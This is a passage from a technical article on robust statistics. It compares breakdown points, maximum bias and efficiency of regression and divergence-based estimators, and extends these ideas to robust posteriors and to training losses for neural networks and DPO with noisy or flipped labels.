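| 1% | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.083 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 1.52 | 1.65 | 2.41 |

With 1% bad data, the worst bias of the MM-estimator is about twenty times that of the median of ratios. With a single coefficient, the median of ratios also has a breakdown point of one half, so the other three estimators offer no extra protection in that case. They have an advantage when there are more coefficients, because their worst bias does not depend on the number of coefficients, while the breakdown point of generalised M-estimators falls as that number grows.

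The table also shows that the MM-estimator's efficiency comes with more bias, because its wider cut-off leaves some weight on bad points at moderate distances. Berrendero and colleagues prove that, under a condition that usually holds, an MM-estimator has a larger worst bias than the S-estimator it starts from. They recommend the less well-known constrained M-estimator, which also combines 95% efficiency with a breakdown point of one half. Its worst bias is about the same as the MM-estimator's with up to 20% bad data and clearly smaller beyond that.

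An estimator can have both bounded influence and a high breakdown point. *A Bounded Influence, High Breakdown, Efficient Regression Estimator* (1993) presents one with an efficiency above 95%. Another way to get both is to give a generalised M-estimator a redescending ψ. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* shows that some estimators of this kind have a breakdown point that doesn't shrink with the dimension, and that the Cauchy ψ gives a breakdown point of one half.

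### Computing cost and instability

The criteria these estimators minimise have many local minima, and exact algorithms work only for small problems. The standard approach is to draw p observations at random, fit a plane exactly through them, compute the criterion for all the data, and repeat. At least one draw must contain no bad points. If 20% of the data are bad, a 99% chance of such a draw requires about 400 draws for 20 coefficients, 322,000 for 50 and 22 billion for 100, according to Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006), in *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*.

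Their fast-S algorithm needs fewer draws because it improves each one:

1. Fit a plane through each random subset.
2. Compute the residuals and their scale, weight each observation by ψ(u)/u, where u is its residual divided by the scale, and refit by weighted least squares. This step never increases the scale.
3. Keep the few candidates with the smallest scales, and repeat step 2 on each until it settles.
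4. Choose the one with the smallest scale.

For 10,000 observations and 45 variables, this took about 44 seconds on a 2006-era PC.

A breakdown point of one half applies to the exact minimum of the estimator's objective function, which the program may not find. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai simulated samples of 400 observations with 36 coefficients, and put 10% of the data far out on a line with slope 1.2. The S-estimator's maximum bias at 10% contamination is 0.88, so in a large sample the exact minimum should follow the true line rather than the outliers. A search using random draws without the improvement step still ended at the wrong line in 84% of samples. Fast-S did so in 7%, and the fast algorithm for least trimmed squares, given about the same computing time, did so in 86%.

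Least median of squares is also sensitive to small changes in ordinary observations. For a single centre, it returns the midpoint of the shortest interval that covers just over half of the observations. In the sleep data that interval must cover six patients, and it runs from 0.8 to 1.4 hours, so the estimate is 1.10. If the value of 1.8 is gradually lowered, the estimate stays at 1.10 until that value passes 1.6. The interval from 1.0 to 1.6 then becomes the shortest, and the estimate jumps to 1.30. A one-minute change in an ordinary value can therefore move the estimate by twelve minutes, although changing the 4.6 to a million would not move it.

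Hettmansperger and Sheather (1992), in *A Cautionary Note on the Method of Least Median Squares*, describe the same behaviour in regression. When two half-samples can be fitted almost equally well, a slight change in the central data can switch the least median of squares fit from one to the other. Ellis (1998), in *Instability of least squares, least absolute deviation and least median of squares*, shows that least absolute deviations can jump as well. Least squares is also unstable, but the known cases are data sets with nearly collinear inputs.

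### Does a finite estimate mean a useful one?

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate infinite. With 40% bad data, least median of squares has not broken down, but its slope can be off by 6.5 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With 49% bad data, the median can be off by two standard deviations. An analyst would consider either estimate useless long before it became infinite.

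The definition also needs a parameter that can go to infinity. *Breakdown and Groups*, the paper that Hampel was discussing, explicitly assumes one. "Beyond all bounds" has no obvious meaning for a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Hampel's original definition covered this case by asking whether the estimate stays away from the edges of its range, but the breakdown point can then depend on the underlying distribution. Yves-Laurent Grize found this for rank correlations in an unpublished 1978 thesis. In one setting the breakdown points were 0.29 for Kendall's coefficient and 0.21 for Spearman's, and in others both were 1.

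Rousseeuw accepted that a high breakdown point is not enough to make a method good, but he considered it necessary. He argued that if a certain type of contamination can ruin a procedure, nobody can guarantee that it will never occur in practice. This is a fair argument for guarding against leverage points, which are common in copied records. It is a weaker argument for requiring a breakdown point of one half, since usually only 5 to 10% of values are wrong. At those levels the maximum-bias curve is more informative, and it can favour an estimator with a lower breakdown point.

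The limit of 1/(p + 1) applies to equivariant estimators, whose coefficients change to match when an analyst replaces the inputs with linear combinations of them. Much work has gone into estimators that keep this property and still reach a breakdown point of one half. Hampel called these estimators "pathological" and thought it more reasonable to give up exact equivariance. A gross error often affects a single variable, such as one mistyped crime rate, and combining the variables spreads that error over several.

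## Can a different distance replace maximum likelihood?

The estimators described so far control an observation's influence by reshaping ψ or by replacing the sum of squares. Another approach starts from the model's density and changes the measure of misfit between model and data. Such a measure, called a divergence, is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Maximum likelihood already minimises one. If the data have density g and the model has density f_θ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

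∫ g(x)·log[g(x)/f_θ(x)] dx.

Only the term −∫ g log f_θ depends on θ. Averaging over the sample in place of g turns this term into minus the average log-likelihood, so minimising the divergence gives the maximum likelihood estimate. Chatla and Mandal (2025) explain in *Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model* that −log f_θ(x) grows without limit as f_θ(x) goes to zero, so improbable observations dominate the sum. Under a standard normal model, an observation at 1 adds 1.4 to the sum and an observation at 10 adds 50.9. The influence curve of maximum likelihood is the score divided by the Fisher information, so it is unbounded whenever the score is.

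Some models have a bounded score. Cojocea (2026) builds such models in *G-Exponential Families through Probability Coordinates*, using the density g₀(x)·exp(ηG(x) − A(η)), where G is a fixed distribution function, g₀ is its density and A(η) makes the total probability 1. The score for η is G(x) − A′(η), which lies between −1 and 1. At η = 0 the influence curve is 12(G(x) − ½), so γ* is 6. If G is the Cauchy distribution function, no member of the family has a finite mean, but maximum likelihood is still B-robust. This protection depends on choosing G correctly in advance, and it doesn't help an analyst who believes the normal model.

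### The density power divergence

In 1998 Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones proposed a family of divergences with a tuning constant α > 0:

d_α(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α)·g·f^α + (1/α)·g^(1+α)] dx.

For any fixed f, the expression in brackets has a minimum of zero at g = f, so this is a divergence. It tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α falls to 0, and at α = 1 it is ∫(f − g)² dx.

The last term doesn't involve θ, and g enters the middle term only through an average, which the sample can supply. The estimate therefore minimises

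∫ f_θ^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α)·[average of f_θ(xᵢ)^α],

and nobody has to estimate g itself. An observation with tiny density now adds almost nothing to the average. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of f_θ(xᵢ)^α·s(xᵢ) = ∫ f_θ^(1+α)·s dx.

The left-hand side is the likelihood equation with each observation weighted by a power of its model density. The right-hand side is the expected value of the left-hand side under the model, and this correction makes the estimator Fisher consistent.

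The correction is zero for the centre of a normal distribution but matters for its standard deviation σ. Without it, σ̂² would be the weighted average of the squared deviations. For normal data with σ = 1, σ̂ would then converge to √(1 − α) instead of 1, because large deviations get less weight. This limit is 0.71 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1.

For the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1, the weights are proportional to exp(−αx²/2), and the influence curve is

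IC(x) = (1 + α)^(3/2)·x·exp(−αx²/2).

This curve redescends after peaking at x = 1/√α, so γ* = (1 + α)^(3/2)/√(αe). The mean of its square gives an efficiency of (1 + 2α)^(3/2)/(1 + α)³.

| α | Efficiency | γ* | Influence at x = 3 | Influence at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1 | ∞ | 3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
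| 1 | 0.65 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

γ* is lowest at α = 0.5. A larger α loses efficiency without lowering γ*, though it reduces the influence of observations three standard deviations out. At 95% efficiency (α = 0.22), γ* is 1.74, between the Huber estimator's 1.64 and the biweight's 1.77.

With the same scale as before, 0.593 hours, the estimate for the sleep data is 1.26 hours at α = 0.25. The patient whose value is 4.6 hours gets 2% of the weight of a patient at the centre.

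### Choosing α from the data

No single α suits every data set, because the best value depends on how many outliers there are and how far out they lie. Cross-validation, which tests each fit on held-out data, is a poor way to choose α because the held-out data contain outliers too.

The usual way to choose α is to estimate the mean squared error for each value and pick the α that minimizes it. The estimated error is the estimator's estimated variance plus the squared distance between the estimate and a pilot estimate, which stands in for the truth. The selected α can depend heavily on the pilot. In the sleep data, with the scale taken as 0.593 and the variance from the normal formula, using the estimate at α = 1 (1.26 hours) as the pilot selects an α of about 0.2 and gives a final estimate of 1.27 hours. Using the ordinary mean (1.58 hours) as the pilot selects α = 0, which gives the mean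 itself.

Basak, Basu and Jones (2021), in *On the ‘optimal’ density power divergence tuning parameter*, refined this technique to remove the dependence on the pilot, by repeating the selection with each new estimate as the next pilot. They report very good numerical performance. Repetition doesn't help the simple version above when the pilot is the mean, because the selection returns the mean again.

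Chatla and Mandal's model adds up many unknown curves, and the mean squared error of each is hard to estimate, so they used the Hyvärinen score instead. This score treats the exponential of the fitting criterion as an unnormalised density for each observation. It needs only the criterion's first and second derivatives with respect to that observation, so the unknown normalising constant drops out.

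### The γ-divergence

The weights in the density power equation don't sum to a fixed number. Outliers get no weight, but the analyst still divides by the full sample size. The γ-divergence, also called the logarithmic density power divergence, takes logarithms of the integrals before combining them. Its estimating equation compares two weighted averages:

Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^γ·s(xᵢ) / Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^γ = ∫ f_θ^(1+γ)·s dx / ∫ f_θ^(1+γ) dx.

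This γ is a tuning constant, unrelated to γ*. For normal data with a known centre, the γ-estimate of σ² is (1 + γ) times the weighted average of the squared deviations. If 10% of the data lies extremely far out, the density power estimate of σ with α = 0.5 is 4% too high, and if 30% does, it is 16% too high. The γ-estimate with γ = 0.5 is exactly right in both cases, because the outliers drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average. For a normal mean with known scale, the two methods give the same estimate.

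Tight clusters of bad values are a danger when the centre and the spread are both unknown. Suppose the bad values form a normal cluster a tenth as wide as the good data. With γ = 0.5, the γ-divergence fits the cluster better than the good data once the cluster holds 32% of the sample. If the bad values are identical, any share is enough, even a single observation, because the criterion goes to minus infinity as the fitted spread shrinks to zero around that value. A program therefore has to look for a sensible local minimum rather than the lowest point. The density power criterion resists identical values until their share reaches α/(1 + α)^(3/2), which is 18% at α = 0.25 and 27% at α = 0.5. This protection is a reason to consider a larger α, and the influence curve doesn't show it.

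### Hellinger distance: efficient and robust

The squared Hellinger distance between two densities f and g is ∫(√g − √f)² dx. Minimising it gives an estimator that seems to contradict the earlier sections. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, proved that this estimator is asymptotically efficient when the model holds and minimax robust in a small Hellinger neighbourhood of the model. Because it is fully efficient, it has the same influence curve as maximum likelihood, which for a normal mean is an unbounded straight line.

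Suppose counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and we replace 1% of them with a single value x. The sample mean and the minimum Hellinger estimator have the same influence curve, x − 2, but the replacement shifts them by different amounts.

| Value of the bad 1% | Shift of the mean | Shift of the Hellinger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
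| 10 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

At x = 10 the influence curve equals 8, so it predicts a shift of 8 times the bad fraction. The actual shift is 7.9 times the bad fraction when one observation in a million is bad, 5.5 times at one in ten thousand, and 0.95 times at 1%. The influence curve is accurate only while the bad fraction is much smaller than the Poisson model's probability of the outlying value, here 0.00004. In that range the square root of the total frequency is nearly a straight line in the bad fraction, and beyond it the square root flattens.

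In *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, Lindsay concluded that the influence curve is a poor measure of the Hellinger estimator's robustness, and replaced it with a residual adjustment function. Let δ be the observed frequency of a value divided by its model probability, minus 1. Maximum likelihood uses δ itself, while the Hellinger estimator uses 2(√(1 + δ) − 1). Both functions have slope 1 at δ = 0, which is why the influence curves agree. When 1% of the counts are 10s, δ at 10 is about 262, and the Hellinger function reduces it to 30. Lindsay showed that the function's curvature at zero governs second-order efficiency and robustness, and that its behaviour for large δ governs breakdown, with a breakdown point of 50% as one of the results.

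The Hellinger estimator's infinite γ* is also a mild defect. For a normal mean and unlimited data, 1% contamination shifts the estimate by at most about 0.024 standard deviations, and 10% shifts it by at most about 0.20. The corresponding limits for the Huber estimator with k = 1.5 are 0.017 and 0.19. The ratio of worst shift to contaminated fraction grows without limit as the fraction shrinks, but it is only about 4.4 at one in a million.

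The choice of distance also determines what counts as a small departure. In *Robust Location Estimates*, Beran calls an estimator robust if it is smooth with respect to Hellinger distance, and links bounded, continuous influence curves to the Prohorov distance, which Hampel used. A distribution with a fraction ε of far outliers lies at a Hellinger distance of about √ε from the model, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 allows only 1% of them. It excludes rounded data altogether, because a discrete distribution lies as far as possible from every continuous density. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* acknowledges this objection.

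With continuous data, the analyst must also estimate g first, usually by smoothing the sample, and choose how much to smooth. The density power divergence avoids this step, which explains much of its popularity.

### Is there a best divergence?

In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) looked for the best choice in a class that contains nearly all of these divergences. Each member has two exponents, α on the model density and β on the data density, and an increasing function that transforms the integrals before they are combined. With β = 1, the identity function gives the density power divergence and the logarithm gives the γ-divergence. At α = β = ½, every allowed function gives the minimum Hellinger estimator.

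Fix the exponents and demand a breakdown point of at least ε*. According to their theorem, the function with the smallest worst-case variance is a power, x^φ, with

φ = −log(1 + β/α) / (β·log(1 − ε*)).

The formula does not depend on the model or the bad data. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, a breakdown point of one half requires φ = 1.58. The density power divergence has φ = 1, and its guaranteed breakdown point is only one third. Among values of α up to 1, the density power divergence is optimal only at α = 1, with a breakdown point of one half. It can be optimal for weaker guarantees at a large α, but a guarantee of one quarter, for example, needs α = 3, where the efficiency for a normal mean is 29%.

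This result needs an independent check because the variance formula behind the theorem leaves out a term that appears in the paper's own influence curve, and some of the reported variances are below the Cramér–Rao bound. In a pure location problem, all these choices of φ give the same estimate.

### One bad cell in a row of data

Weighting whole rows wastes good data when an error affects only one variable. If each cell of a table has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of the rows contain an error when there are 20 variables, and about 64% do when there are 50. With 50 variables, the table lacks the majority of clean rows that some estimators need.

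The density power divergence is hard to use with many variables, because its criterion requires integrating f_θ^(1+α) over all of them, which is often impossible. The estimator also loses efficiency as variables are added, because the densities of good rows vary more and their weights become very unequal. For the mean of normal data with known covariances and α = 0.25, efficiency falls from 94% with one variable to 64% with 20 and 35% with 50.

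Ghosh, Agostinelli and Basu (2026), in *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation*, apply the divergence to small groups of variables, usually pairs, and add up the results. Each pair needs only a two-dimensional integral. For normal data, a row's weight in a given pair is exp(−αΔ/2), where Δ is the squared distance of its two values from the pair's centre, allowing for their correlation. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs. One wrong cell affects 19 of them, so the row still contributes fully to the other 171.

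The estimator is Fisher consistent as long as the model for each pair is right, even if the joint model is wrong. It is B-robust for every α > 0, and it can skip pairs with missing values. In simulations with normal data, it performed about as well as existing methods for contaminated cells, and it still produced an estimate at contamination levels where one of the main competing methods failed. It also works for skewed data, such as the ordered split times of ultramarathon runners. Ghosh and colleagues leave choosing α from the data to future work.

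### Robust posteriors

Bayesian statistics combines a prior distribution for θ with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. The likelihood is exp(−Σ loss), where an observation's loss is −log f_θ(x), so the posterior inherits the sensitivity of maximum likelihood. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, study what happens when a robust loss ρ replaces −log f_θ:

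posterior ∝ prior(θ)·exp(−Σ ρ(xᵢ, θ)).

In large samples this posterior is approximately normal and centred at the M-estimate for ρ. If that M-estimator isn't Fisher consistent, the posterior concentrates around the wrong value, so Marusic and colleagues propose a recentring correction like Huber's. The posterior can also be too wide. On normal data with the Huber loss and k = 1.345, its variance is 1.22/n but the estimate's sampling variance is 1.05/n, which makes a 95% posterior interval about 8% too wide.

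They define an influence curve for the whole posterior and prove that it can be bounded only if the derivative of the loss is bounded. They also define a posterior breakdown point. With an uninformative prior and a convex loss with bounded derivative, this breakdown point is one half, as for the M-estimator.

An informative prior can change this. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten observations all equal a million. Under the Huber loss, each observation pulls with strength at most 1.345, while the prior's pull towards zero grows in proportion to θ. The prior balances the combined pull of the ten observations at θ = 13.45, and the posterior stays there even if the observations move to a billion. Even if all ten observations are bad, they can't move this posterior arbitrarily far, so it has no breakdown point.

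With a loss that levels off, such as the biweight's, the posterior returns to the prior when all the data are far from it, because the loss is then practically constant wherever the prior has appreciable weight. With a flat prior, the total probability is infinite, so there is no posterior. The density power loss for a normal mean with known scale also levels off and has the same defect. Marusic and colleagues consider this undesirable and recommend only robust losses for which exp(−ρ) can serve as a likelihood. The Huber loss qualifies, because exp(−ρ) is then proportional to Huber's least favourable density.

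## Do robust training losses limit the effect of outliers and wrong labels?

A neural network turns an input x into an output z using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the targets or labels. Each step is computed from the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over a batch of examples. An example therefore affects the network through its gradient, much as an observation affects an M-estimate through ψ.

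Write w for the weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. By the chain rule,

gradient = (∂z/∂w)ᵀ · (∂ℓ/∂z).

We call ∂ℓ/∂z the error term and ∂z/∂w the position term. In linear regression with squared error, the error term is minus the residual and the position term is x, so their product is again residual times position, up to sign. Changing the loss changes only the error term.

The Huber loss for a regression network is r²/2 when the residual r is at most k in size, and k|r| − k²/2 beyond that. Its error term never exceeds k in size, however wrong the target is. The position term has no limit, as with leverage points in linear regression, and in a network it also changes during training. In the network z = a·b·x, with weights a and b, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are bx and ax. If training doubles both weights, every example's position term doubles even though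 the data haven't changed.

If k is far below the typical residual, the Huber loss acts like the absolute error, and the network predicts the median target at each input instead of the mean. For exponentially distributed waiting times, the median is 31% below the mean.

### Cross-entropy already limits the error term

A classification network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j)/Σ exp(z_i). The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the example's label. Its error term is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label, and the squared length of that vector is

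(1 − p_y)² + (sum of p_j² over the other classes) ≤ 2(1 − p_y)².

The length of the error term is therefore at most √2, but the loss has no upper limit. The loss is 6.9 when p_y is a thousandth and 13.8 when p_y is a millionth. Logistic regression, the two-class case, also has a bounded error term and an unbounded loss.

Wrong labels still do harm, partly because the position term can be large and partly because the error term stays large for a wrong label while it shrinks for correct ones. Suppose one of a hundred similar photos of cats is labelled "dog", and a network gives each photo 99% for cat and 1% for dog. The error term has length 0.014 for each correct label and 1.40 for the wrong one, so the wrong label balances the other 99. If the network had to treat all hundred photos alike, it would stay at 99% and classify them all correctly. But a large network can respond to details of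 the mislabelled photo, and the other photos do little to oppose that change, so training continues until the network has learned the wrong label.

### The mean absolute error

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) calls a loss symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same constant C for every output. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but the mean absolute error is, with C = 2K − 2, because for classification it equals 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of label y.

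Suppose each label is wrong with probability η and all wrong labels are equally likely. Let R be a classifier's average loss on the correct labels. Its average loss on the noisy labels is

(1 − η)R + η(C − R)/(K − 1) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]·R.

This is a constant plus a multiple of R. The multiplier is positive when η < (K − 1)/K, so the same classifier then minimises both averages. With ten classes, this holds for any share of wrong labels below 90%.

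Uniform label noise acts here like symmetric contamination in Huber's game, because the errors cancel. If some wrong labels are more likely than others, the theorem also requires a classifier with zero loss on the clean data, a condition that Ghosh and colleagues call restrictive.

The theorem also explains less than it seems to, because cross-entropy would classify everything correctly too if data were unlimited. With 40% uniform noise over ten classes, an ideal network trained with cross-entropy would output 0.6 for the correct class and 0.044 for each of the others. In practice, much of the damage from wrong labels comes from fitting a finite set of noisy labels.

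The mean absolute error nevertheless did better in the experiments. With 60% of the labels wrong, it reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 59% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the figures were 53% and 31%.

The mean absolute error trains slowly, though. Its error term is the cross-entropy one multiplied by 2p_y, so it goes to zero as p_y does. This makes it a redescending ψ, which needs a good starting point. A new network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so every example starts out looking like an outlier. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using clean labels. The mean absolute error never passed 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data (epochs), while cross-entropy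 reached 39.9% after seven.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. Its error term is the cross-entropy error term multiplied by p_y^q. The density power divergence also weights observations by a power of their model probability, but it includes a correction for Fisher consistency that this loss lacks.

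The table gives the length of the error term when all the remaining probability is on one other class.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for cross-entropy and 9.0% for the mean absolute error. These figures come from the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out noisy data, so they include the benefit of early stopping. For CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu also reported accuracy after the last epoch, long after the network had begun to overfit. Generalised cross-entropy scored 64.8%, barely above the 62.4% of cross-entropy, while a truncated version, whose gradient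 is zero whenever p_y is at most 0.5, scored 79.1%. The cut-off works like a rejection point and also needs a good start, so Zhang and Sabuncu trained on all the data before applying it.

### Recent comparisons on images

Later losses mostly combine two parts, one for robustness and one for fast training. A popular choice adds normalised cross-entropy, which is cross-entropy divided by its sum over all possible labels, to a multiple of the mean absolute error. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) instead starts from the unhinged loss, which is the average logit minus the label's logit. The error term of this loss has the same length whatever the network predicts, so correctly labelled examples keep influencing training after the network has learned them and continue to outweigh the wrong ones. But the loss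 has no minimum, because the logits can always grow. At the start of training, when all logits are equal, cross-entropy has the same gradient as the unhinged loss.

Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared about sixteen losses on the same networks, with three runs each. Their own losses sum two parts, one that treats each class probability separately and one that compares the label's probability with that of every other class in turn. The table shows test accuracy in percent for five of the losses. In the "Uniform" column, 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. In the "Class-dependent" column, 40% of the labels in each affected class are switched to one particular other class. On CIFAR-10, the usual version of this noise, which Zhang and Sabuncu also used, affects only five of the ten classes, so about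 20% of all labels are wrong. The last column uses labels from human annotators (for CIFAR-10, the worst set available).

| Data and loss | Clean | Uniform | Class-dependent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 75.2 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Normalised plus absolute error | 91.0 | 85.9 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
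| Hu and Ma, quadratic version | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 49.7 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 29.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| Normalised plus absolute error | 68.0 | 58.1 | 42.1 | 55.1 |
| Hu and Ma, quadratic version | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

The best robust losses now do not reduce accuracy on clean labels, and they raise it by 7 to 30 points on noisy ones. Older robust losses did much better against uniform noise than against class-dependent noise, where generalised cross-entropy did not improve accuracy. Normalised cross-entropy satisfies the symmetry condition, but on clean CIFAR-100 it scores 42 points below ordinary cross-entropy. Hu and Ma found that, in several noisy settings, the test accuracy of two representative robust losses levelled off or fell late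 in training.

The gain can be much smaller when the starting accuracy is high. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), which studied noisy text labels, reports that replacing cross-entropy with a multiple of the mean absolute error on examples its detector had flagged as noisy raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

### Preference data

Language models also learn from comparisons in which an annotator has marked one of two responses as better, commonly through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let m be a constant times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. DPO treats p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) as the probability of the reported preference and minimises −log p. This is cross-entropy with two labels, and its error term has size 1 − p. The position term depends on the difference between the model's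 representations of the two responses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the length of this difference to measure how much a reversed label could matter.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied influence functions to DPO and several variants and found that none was redescending. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, uses the density power divergence, which multiplies the influence of a reversed label by p^γ. A redescending loss doesn't start slowly here, as it does with 100 classes, because p begins at one half for every comparison. The proof assumes that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, so the limit on the position term is assumed, not proved.

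With 40% of the labels reversed, GPT-4 preferred a 12-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 64.7% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO and 60.2% when it was trained with DPO. Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels, which was about 25% for Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences. This figure is uncertain because, in a test with 40% reversed labels, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8, although the estimates were nearly exact on another dataset.

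Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight that stays at 1 if the model's prediction matches the label and falls if it strongly contradicts the label. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some labels at random. The table shows how often a separate scoring model scored this model's answers above those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so 50% is a tie.

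| Method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Loss corrected for the known share | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

*PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each comparison as possibly right, reversed or uninformative and mixes the corresponding losses. Luo and colleagues found that the share of its corrections that fell on reversed labels matched the share of reversed labels in the data, as expected by chance. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't be the main reason for its success. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed.

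The reliability weights were better targeted, but they caught only about 30% of the reversed labels and also lowered the weight of 11 to 13% of the other labels. In simulations with a linear model and clear-cut errors, the same method caught 95% and wrongly flagged 0.8%. Part of the gap is unavoidable because a vote against the majority preference may be an error or an honest minority opinion. If 73% of annotators would prefer one response, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knows the 73% figure will misjudge 27% of the votes for the other response.

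### Networks can still learn down-weighted examples

For any single example, cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and the mean absolute error are lowest at p_y = 1, whether or not the label is right. A network that can fit any set of labels therefore minimises the total loss by learning the wrong ones too. A robust loss changes how quickly the network learns the wrong labels, but not where the minimum is. Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to finite samples, but the guarantee is useful only if the network's capacity is small compared with the number of examples.

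Linear regression with at least as many coefficients as observations behaves the same way. In general, every leverage is then 1, and the fit passes through every point for any set of positive weights.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using fixed weights that counted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs their effect had mostly disappeared. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases gave the same result. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports consistent findings from a repeat of the experiments.

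A short calculation shows why. If the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight of 1/256 gives about e^(−(m + 5.5)), which is equivalent to adding 5.5 to the margin. When the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss, so the margins grow without limit and the added 5.5 becomes negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal version of this argument.

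The weights p_y^q in generalised cross-entropy change during training, but that doesn't necessarily help, because they rise as the network starts to fit a wrong label. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that keep updating the weights during training give a result close to that of unweighted training when the network has more than enough capacity to fit the data. Adding a small penalty on large network parameters did not change this. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the effect of importance weights, by an amount that depended on the penalty's strength.

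Stopping training early often limits the effect of wrong labels, because networks tend to learn correct labels first. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks trained with standard gradient descent fitted all their labels after a median of 18 epochs when the labels were clean and 113 to 122 epochs when some were wrong. Using 1,000 noisy held-out examples to choose the stopping point lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points on average.

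However, networks can fit the wrong labels before the correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found this in networks learning arithmetic when every step used the full dataset, and early in training on handwritten digits. A loss that gives more weight to labels with a high p_y would then favour the wrong ones.

### No single parameter to be wrong about

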